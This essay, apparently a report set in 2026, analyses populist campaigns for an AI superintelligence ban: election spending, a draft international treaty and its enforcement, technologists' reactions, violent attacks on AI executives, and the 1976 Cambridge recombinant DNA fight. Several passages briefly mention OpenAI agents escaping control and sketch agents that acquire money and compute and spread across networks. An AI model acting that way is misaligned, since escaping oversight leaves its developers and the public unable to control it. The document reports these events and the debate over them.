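Three pressures preceded the accord: voters were angry and an election was five weeks away, companies had lost control of AI systems over the summer, and some company leaders had asked for rules. The leaders' requests fit the accord's content best, because the arrangement depends on the companies' consent. Public anger and the accidents help more to explain the timing, since Trump had been resisting oversight at the United Nations only days earlier. If a company misses the December deadline, the White House will have to decide whether to enforce the accord, which will be a better test of it than the signing was.

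Some Republicans responded to the accidents without using populist language. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had promised in July 2025 to keep pursuing preemption. In October he said that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". He was worried about machines escaping control rather than about their owners' wealth.

### Warren and the Democratic hopefuls

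Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the day after Sanders and Bannon spoke. The timing suggests that the campaign had some effect, but Warren has attacked large companies for most of her career, so she was one of the easiest senators to win over. Sanders had also brought AI experts to brief senators that month, so either the rally or his work within the Senate could have encouraged her.

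Progressives wanted presidential candidates to go further. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. In the same weeks, two possible candidates chose milder measures. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered his officials to speed up a law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies.

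### What the midterms decided

In an interview with ChinaTalk that summer, Anton Leicht said that politicians in both parties were "still hiding" on AI, waiting to see which races it affected before committing themselves. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Hashim wrote the morning after the election that they might hold as many as 261 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

Rival super PACs had tried to influence the result. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law in place of state ones. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. *AI super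 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million from another tracker.

In this election the industry's opponents spent about 60% more than its supporters, which complicates Alex McCoy's argument that safety advocates need a mass movement because they can't match the industry's money. However, Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, so part of the contest was between AI companies. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic donated to a linked nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

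The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry-funded group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favour regulation as "far from silenced" after that night's primaries.

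AI super PACs then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, public anger helped campaigners even where it elected nobody, because it made the industry's money less welcome. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

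In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, but Democrats also won in many places where nobody had coined such a nickname. Most Republicans supported by either side's money lost, including those backed by groups that favour regulation. Their party seems to have mattered far more than which side of the AI debate backed them.

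Both sides' impressive election records deserve suspicion because they may include many easy races. After the summer primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won theirs. By November, all 11 targets of two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

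| Result | What supporters could conclude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **40 of 41** local measures went against data centres | Voters reject the AI industry | Noise, land use and electricity bills |
| **11 of 11** targets of populist groups lost | Attacking friends of the industry works | A national swing and a careful choice of targets |
| **25 of 28** candidates backed by Leading the Future won primaries | The industry's money works | A preference for candidates who were already ahead |
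| **56%** of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | AI helped to decide the election | Voters can name many major factors, and this one includes local building projects |

The last figure comes from an NBC exit poll that Gage cites. Hashim judged that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) is closer to the populist account. It argues that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy instead of the people.

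Populists appeal to that sense, which existed long before anyone campaigned against superintelligence. The election therefore gives good evidence that attacking AI companies was safe for a candidate, weaker evidence that it won seats, and hardly any evidence about a ban. Still, the winners may act as if AI had mattered more than it did. Leicht expected politicians of both parties to enter 2027 believing they could not face another election without having acted on AI.

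### Blocking is easier than building

The campaigners' clearest victories have come from blocking things. They stopped Congress from barring state AI laws in July and December 2025, and stopped companies from building data centres in 2026. When they asked for something new, they got a pared-back order or a voluntary accord. Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, anticipated this difficulty. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want", she said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*.

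Research on lobbying suggests that the difficulty of changing policy isn't unique to AI. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy on most had not changed after four years. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay estimated that it took about 3.5 lobbyists supporting a proposal to offset one opposing it. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a president, and its opponents need to win at only one stage.

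McKay's ratio helps explain why the same coalition could look so strong one year and so weak the next. In July 2025 the moratorium was the new proposal, so Bannon and the child safety groups had the easier task of blocking it. A ban on superintelligence would also be a new proposal, but the industry would be the side trying to block it. Her estimate comes from lobbying on ordinary bills, so the number doesn't carry over directly to a ban, though opponents of a ban would probably still have the advantage.

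Campaigners could try to make advanced models easier to block by supporting a licensing system like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require a company to get permission for each advanced model. Opponents of a model would then only have to persuade a regulator to refuse permission, much as residents persuade a council to refuse a building permit. Campaigners would first have to get the licensing law passed.

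Even after the Democrats' victory, a campaign that appeals only to the left cannot get a ban enacted while Trump is president and opposes it. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate on a bill. Trump could then veto the ban. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives, assuming that every Democrat voted for it.

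A broad coalition should help a bill in its early stages. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz found that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills supported by a diverse set of interests. Larger coalitions and bigger donations did not have the same association. Lorenz measured diversity by kind of interest, such as unions and manufacturers, rather than by left and right. He also studied which bills committees consider, and a committee can consider a bill without passing it.

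### What officials made of the messengers

Bannon and Kremer do not seem to have deterred many Democrats from voting on the same side. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington sponsored the July amendment with Blackburn, and every Democrat voted the way Bannon wanted. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance that ran from Sanders and the unions to Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps run Public First, compared the later coalition with Kremer to the French resistance, in which people of opposing ideologies fought a common enemy. However, voting alongside someone is easy for a politician, and it is harder to find Democrats in office who adopted Kremer's own proposals.

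The evidence that Sanders put Republicans off is just as weak. After Cruz's defeat in July 2025, he said on the Senate floor that China and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased. But almost all his colleagues had voted with those groups, as he had, so the prospect of pleasing them hadn't deterred the Senate. The superintelligence bill is a harder test because Sanders's name is on it. But Republicans in Congress had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, so they probably didn't need Sanders as a reason to oppose a permanent ban with prison sentences.

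White House figures attacked the campaign's motives. Sacks dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", and senior officials later criticised effective altruism. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, was more diplomatic, saying the administration was committed to American dominance in AI and to creating opportunities for workers. As with the protests against data centres, suspicion of the campaign's backers was probably not the main reason the White House refused.

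Access to Trump mattered as well as reputation. Davis could text Trump, and in July 2025 he used that access to ask him to stay silent while Bannon's listeners filled senators' voicemail. Kremer has avoided targeting Trump. "It's really not about President Trump", she said, and put the responsibility on lawmakers. That probably protects her standing with his supporters, but it also excuses Trump, who can veto any law the campaigners get through Congress.

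### A quieter campaign in Britain

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that pays YouTube creators, has also tried to win over politicians one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), a staff member's account, describes meetings with more than 70 British legislators between late 2024 and May 2025. A little over a third were from the House of Commons, and the rest were from the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The meetings covered the risk of extinction and warnings about it from scientists and company leaders, with much less emphasis on villains than in a speech by Sanders or Bannon.

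ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement it asked legislators to sign called only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement also said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. By December 2025 more than 100 British politicians from several parties had signed, according to the Guardian. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto but had still not introduced a bill.

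The briefings persuaded elected politicians to sign a warning about superintelligence itself. Bannon's listeners did not attempt this in July 2025, and local opponents of data centres seldom do. But a signature commits a legislator to less than a vote, and even if all 100 signatories had sat at Westminster, they would have been under a tenth of its members. British party leaders also control what their members vote on more tightly than American ones do, so backbench supporters cannot easily force a bill through. The agreement ControlAI had built on the danger had not yet changed the law. The American populists had changed several decisions, but they had not built much agreement on superintelligence.

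## Whose cooperation would a ban depend on, and how have technologists reacted?

Voters and legislators could pass a ban on superintelligence, but engineers, inspectors and foreign governments would have to make it work. Critics of the populist framing fear that it will alienate these groups. How much that matters depends on which parts of enforcement need willing help, rather than help that governments can compel.

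### What enforcement would involve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit whose president is Nate Soares, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would turn the demand of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence into rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its executive council.

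The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the draft limits how much computing developers may use to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the Sanders and Casar bill treats a system as advanced. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

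A limit on computing can be enforced only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the size limit could train a small model in secret, but would struggle to train a banned one.

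That protection would weaken as developers found more efficient methods. On past trends, the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take a little over 10^22 in four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

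Forbidden research would be harder to find than a data centre, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it. Under the draft, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each such inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft lets both countries rely on their own spies and satellites, and permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

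| Task | Who must do it | Can law compel them, or must they be willing? |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining the banned systems** | Legislators and regulators, with advice from AI researchers | Law can fix a number, but choosing it well and updating it takes willing experts |
| **Tracking chips** | Chipmakers, sellers, data-centre owners, customs officers and police | Mostly compulsion, in countries that have joined |
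| **Inspecting data centres** | Operators, who must open the doors, and engineers, who must check what the chips are doing | Law can compel access, but checking takes willing experts |
| **Detecting hidden work** | Intelligence agencies, researchers and whistleblowers | Law can compel an interview, but not a tip-off |
| **Reaching agreement with other states** | Presidents and diplomats, above all in Washington and Beijing | China must be willing, though sanctions may persuade weaker states |

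Governments can compel some of the cooperation a ban would need without the companies' approval. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. But Congress cannot simply order foreign firms to admit inspectors, so their cooperation would depend largely on their own governments.

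A ban would depend most on China's cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

Expertise is the other scarce resource. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based partly on counting the contributors listed in the companies' papers, and think that only hundreds of them are critical. David Luan, who headed Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. With so few experts, it is practical to keep track of researchers, but a regulator would probably have to recruit its best inspectors from the profession it was restricting. Under the draft,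 somebody has to read a developer's training code and decide whether it uses only approved methods, and an inspector who only partly understands the code could miss a violation.

Money may buy some of this help. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so they would not sell their skills to countries seeking a bomb. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but many would be looking for work after a ban. Scher and colleagues also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to forgo certain dangerous genetic experiments. They agreed because they were worried about the danger, which did not require them to like any politician.

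### Technologists who joined the campaign

Several employees of AI companies have publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to gambling on the result. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both men endorsed the bill even though its sponsors had announced it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", but in these statements they gave the expert warning and did not use the sponsors' language.

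Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, went further when he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his explanation: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Less than a week later, Axios reported that he would speak at the Pro-Human Assembly with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. In the same article, Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers from the beginning.

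Coxon blamed the companies for recklessness rather than for their wealth, so his argument only partly matches the populist one. But he was evidently willing to appear with populists of the left and the right. He had already resigned, though, and an engineer who still works at Anthropic would have to face colleagues after appearing on a programme with Bannon.

A populist campaign might lose people like Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science (research on making AI do what its developers intend). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But he also believed his employer was "trying its best". He accepts almost all of the expert warning but rejects much of the blame. Campaigners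 could plausibly ask him to help write a safety standard, but would find it harder to get him to sign a letter calling his employers villains.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking Washington to help build tools for slowing AI, attracted more support inside the AI companies than any other request. It does not blame anyone, and says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter asks for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Reuters reported that two nonprofits supported the letter. One was Encode, which Anton Leicht treats as a model of a narrow advocacy group.

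The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Of the first-day signatories, 267, almost a quarter, withheld their names. If so many people preferred to support a mild request anonymously, public endorsements of a ban are probably a poor guide to how many people privately favour one.

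The letter's polite wording may partly explain why it drew support from many more employees than the bill did, but the bill would also outlaw much of the signatories' work. The 2025 statement demanded a prohibition in equally polite language and won much less support inside the companies than the letter did. The demand for a ban may therefore deter insiders more than hostile language does.

### Technologists who objected

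Technologists who have objected in print to the populist language itself are hard to find. The clearest example is a signatory of the 2025 statement who then complained about the "brand of populism" in the organisers' email. That critic was predicting how undecided employees of big technology companies would react, and did not report changing sides.

Most objections concern the policy itself. The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In the statement from ITIF (2026), Daniel Castro argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families. The OpenAI employee who refused to sign the 2025 statement also objected to its substance. Dropping the attacks on billionaires would not have answered either objection.

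Other technologists dislike the allies' demands. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun reports that her friends in the industry think halting data centres is foolish, because companies will build them in other countries or in space. She thinks her friends are probably right on the details but have missed the point. Most people don't know anyone who works at an AI company, so they use "whatever leverage they can get", and they can fight a local building permit.

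Some in the industry were hostile to AI safety groups before the populist campaigns of 2026. Transformer quotes a former Biden official's earlier remark that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks "they're the devil". Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", which is a fairly populist complaint about a hidden elite. Campaigners would probably not have won over such people by speaking more gently about billionaires.

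The shortage of published complaints is only weak evidence that nobody minds. An engineer who finds Sanders's speeches insulting could ignore the letter, stay in her job and never apply to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, without campaigners knowing that the speeches had put her off.

### The surveys that exist and the people they miss

Surveys show that many AI experts are concerned about the technology. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of experts drawn from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a smaller survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 98% thought that laboratories should test for them.

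These results suggest that a campaign about danger has many potential allies in the profession. They do not measure support for a ban, since a company could pause one project after a bad test result without any law. Both surveys predate the populist campaigns, so they cannot show whether talk of oligarchs has gained or lost support among technologists.

No published survey appears to cover how AI researchers react to populist arguments, or whether those arguments would affect their willingness to work for a regulator. The employees who signed the July letter were self-selected, so they cannot be treated as representative of the thousands of colleagues who did not sign.

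Researchers at famous laboratories have spoken to journalists, but much less is known about the other people in the table. MIRI estimates that around a million people work for the main makers of AI hardware, and some of them would have to help track chips. The technicians who install chips in data centres would be among the first to notice a hidden cluster. Intelligence analysts and career civil servants would do much of the remaining work. Nobody seems to have asked any of these groups what they think of the campaigns.

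Chinese researchers and officials are the most important omission. An attack on American billionaires might not trouble them, and some might agree with it. Bannon's demand to "quarantine" China from American AI seems more likely to offend them, and a ban would require their agreement. Left-wing and right-wing populism are therefore different messages, and their effects abroad may differ.

### What company leaders asked for, and why

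After a year of attacks, the chief executives were still open to some regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. In July both companies backed their employees' letter, according to Semafor.

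On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should be slower, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei asked for more time between major advances, not a halt, so that companies could evaluate each new model properly. He also wanted independent auditors, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's work, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the same day that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

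They cited danger, not public anger. Amodei wrote that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the technology. He pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer and warned that future systems might spread bots across the internet that nobody could remove. Altman called the escape "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies believed none of them could risk slowing down alone.

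Bannon explained the change differently, claiming that the oligarchs were "finally being forced to admit" the truth. He could be partly right, since executives have little reason to announce that they fear voters. But OpenAI and Anthropic had called for coordination in June, before the July accident and the September rally. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's announcement, which also fits pressure from inside. Public anger may have made restraint better for a company's reputation without being the reason anyone first proposed it.

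Two other responses refer to public discontent more directly. Wilkins (2026) reported in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* that in June the investor Mark Cuban warned that data centres had become "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and the wealth it creates. Cuban made his fortune in the dot-com boom and does not run a leading AI laboratory. In April Sun noted that an OpenAI policy paper suggested higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour week and criticised the concentration of wealth in "firms like OpenAI". She read it as a sign that the political mood had changed. If popular anger won anything from OpenAI that spring, it was a proposal to share wealth, which would not prevent superintelligence.

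Not every company leader wanted to slow down. On the day employees published their letter, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" widely available. He said superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". Like the campaigners, he appeals to ordinary people against a powerful few, but he does so to defend building the technology. Campaigners who rely only on resentment of concentrated power may find that their audience is also open to his argument.

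Companies can also promise cooperation and not follow through. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, said that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI was resisting these audits while welcoming evaluators it was free to turn away. Only auditors it could not refuse would be of much use in enforcing a ban.

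Dean Ball's case suggests that events have moved some technologists further than any speech has. In 2025 he criticised the Statement on Superintelligence and thought a deadly AI takeover extremely unlikely. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he warned that a "genuine loss of control event" was "entirely possible if we do not act". He was imagining AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents might escape control without killing anyone, so he had not necessarily abandoned his earlier estimate. But he was now publicly describing the danger that the campaigners want to prevent, even though a populist would probably class him with the industry.

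### The attacks of April 2026

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman in Indiana, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had recently approved a data centre in his district. At a public meeting, he had said it should create 300 jobs over three years, and people had booed him. Sun described the shooting within about a week and did not name a suspect.

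The petrol bomb attack on Altman's house happened between three and four in the morning on 10 April. Police arrested the 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, aged 23 and 25, for shooting at the same house. They released both during the investigation, and neither had any reported connection to the first man. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Press accounts from that month describe arrests but no trial, so the charge against the first suspect and any account of his motives remain allegations.

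In an online post about extinction, he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "gambling with your future and the lives of your children", and added that "these people are almost nothing like you". The post combines a warning that everyone might die with something close to the moral division between people and elite that political scientists treat as the core of populism. Much less is known about the beliefs behind the other attacks. The Indiana note concerned a building project, and no motive has emerged for the shooting at Altman's house.

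Five months later Coxon also accused AI companies of "gambling" with people's lives. Nobody has suggested that he is dangerous. A movement would find it hard to prevent violence by banning particular phrases, because a worried researcher and a man accused of arson can use almost the same words.

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Sun found that most people who work on AI safety condemned the attack too, including some of Altman's harshest critics. The people who most fear superintelligence were generally horrified. On Instagram and Reddit, many strangers were delighted, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Much of the applause came from people with no obvious interest in superintelligence. Brian Merchant argued that people were angry at billionaires who seem to answer to nobody.

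### Does hostile rhetoric make violence more likely?

The Center for AI Safety had faced a smaller version of this problem when it dropped John Sherman over his remark about burning down the laboratories. It said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down once it learned about the risk. If so, he was predicting a reaction rather than recommending arson, but a listener could easily have missed the difference.

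The Center needs officials and AI researchers to be willing to talk to it, so it had good reason to act quickly. But the decision also had a downside. The Center had hired Sherman because he could talk to people outside the field, and his ability to provoke strong feelings was part of what made him useful.

Sun argues that rhetoric matters. She calls violence "an expected consequence" of it, especially of the more inflammatory language, though she does not blame AI safety writing or critical journalism. The reasoning is that violence can look like the lesser evil to a listener who comes to believe that AI will kill everyone, then that a few identifiable people are responsible, and finally that no lawful means will stop them. Transformer makes a related comparison with the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one.

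Expert warnings encourage only the first step, and populist attacks on billionaires encourage the second. A campaign that makes both arguments leaves its audience one step away. This is a reason for caution about the combination in particular, because an activist who only thinks Altman is greedy sees no emergency, and one who only fears an accident caused by competition between companies has no single person to blame.

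Defenders of a mass movement reply that organising works against the third step. People who go to meetings, telephone senators and win a vote over a data centre have evidence that lawful action can succeed. Transformer argues that the alternative is for safety advocates to keep quiet while populists and isolated extremists speak to the public. Sherman says his task is "about persuading people that they can make a difference".

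The suspect's case does not clearly support either side. He had found a campaign group that rejects violence, and if the allegations are true, that did not stop him. But he reportedly posted only 34 messages in PauseAI's chat over a couple of years, and Sherman does not mean online chat when he talks about organising. Nobody knows whether a local team that gave him something to do would have made any difference.

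Sun doubts that either softer language or better organising would be enough. She expects more violence unless politicians agree on a plan that addresses the public's main fears and shares the gains from AI. If she is right, campaigners have less control over the risk than either side of this argument assumes, because much of the anger comes from insecure jobs and distrust of institutions. A few incidents within about two weeks can't settle the matter. Researchers would need to compare a long record of threats against AI staff and officials with changes in what campaigners say and how many people they organise.

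The violence could also make a ban harder to enforce. MIRI's plan would have governments track where AI researchers work and interview them about what they do, while keeping as much of that information confidential as possible. Researchers who remember that a suspect allegedly carried a list of executives' home addresses may still hesitate to put their names on a government register, even if they support the ban.

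## What happened when earlier movements set the public against experts or industry?

In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop biologists at Harvard and MIT from splicing genes. A few years later the nuclear freeze campaign urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, and in the late 1990s many Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops. All three efforts influenced governments, but only the European opposition to GM crops kept a technology largely out of use.

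### Cambridge, 1976: a mayor against Harvard

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, federal guidelines assigned these experiments, according to their risk, to laboratories ranging from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure). Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university advertised the required public meeting in a local paper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA.

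Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to ease the city's parking problems. He called public hearings on the laboratory. "It's the people versus the scientific world," he said in a recording replayed in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025). He warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. Protesters unfurled a banner reading "No recombination without representation".

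Some of Vellucci's best arguments came from scientists. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told the council that people in his own laboratories got sick. He compared the federal guidelines, which grew out of a meeting of the researchers, to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Because he testified, some colleagues walked past him without a greeting for years. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, also opposed the research. Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel laureates disagreed, a layman would have to decide, and he sided with the doubters. Like today's campaigners against superintelligence, he chose among experts instead of rejecting them all.

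Vellucci wanted to halt all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. In July the council voted 5–4 for three months instead. The halt covered only P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who thought it too narrow. Some later accounts say it covered all the research. Harvard and MIT scientists used the time to set up stalls in the street and invite councillors' representatives into their laboratories. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that many residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt. AI companies that volunteer to slow down could face the same suspicion.

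The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Both Wald and a leading supporter of the research praised the board's work, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the student newspaper's report on the verdict.

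In February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It also created a committee that could visit laboratories, and it let the city fine violators $200 a day or close them down. Unlike the federal guidelines, it covered privately funded work.

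Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that during the debate Councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Instead, some Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT or in New York while Harvard's laboratory was unfinished. Walter Gilbert flew to England with his students and what he called a laboratory in a kit. In DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls spending a month in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment, trying and failing to make human insulin in bacteria.

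No national law followed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, and Harvard pressed for federal control of the standards, largely because of its friction with the city. Scientists lobbied hard against strict regulation, and the evidence increasingly supported them. They had developed a weakened bacterial strain that would die outside the laboratory, and tests in a P4 facility of experiments thought to be risky gave reassuring results. Federal officials relaxed the guidelines so much that Harvard turned its planned laboratory into offices.

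The local rules lasted. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already had this debate, unlike neighbouring towns. Biogen told officials that they had repealed the 1977 rules by accident. It accepted inspections and fees but objected to a full yearly permit review, which could have let the city close a plant that had cost millions. A rival, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in neighbouring Somerville after 200 residents came to question its plans. It opened a laboratory in Boston, then moved to Cambridge in 1982.

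By then Vellucci wanted the taxes and jobs. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that the mayor told him in private, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in the city. Ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) notes that activists and populist mayors had asked for the early rules, while industry groups and property developers asked for many of the later ones.

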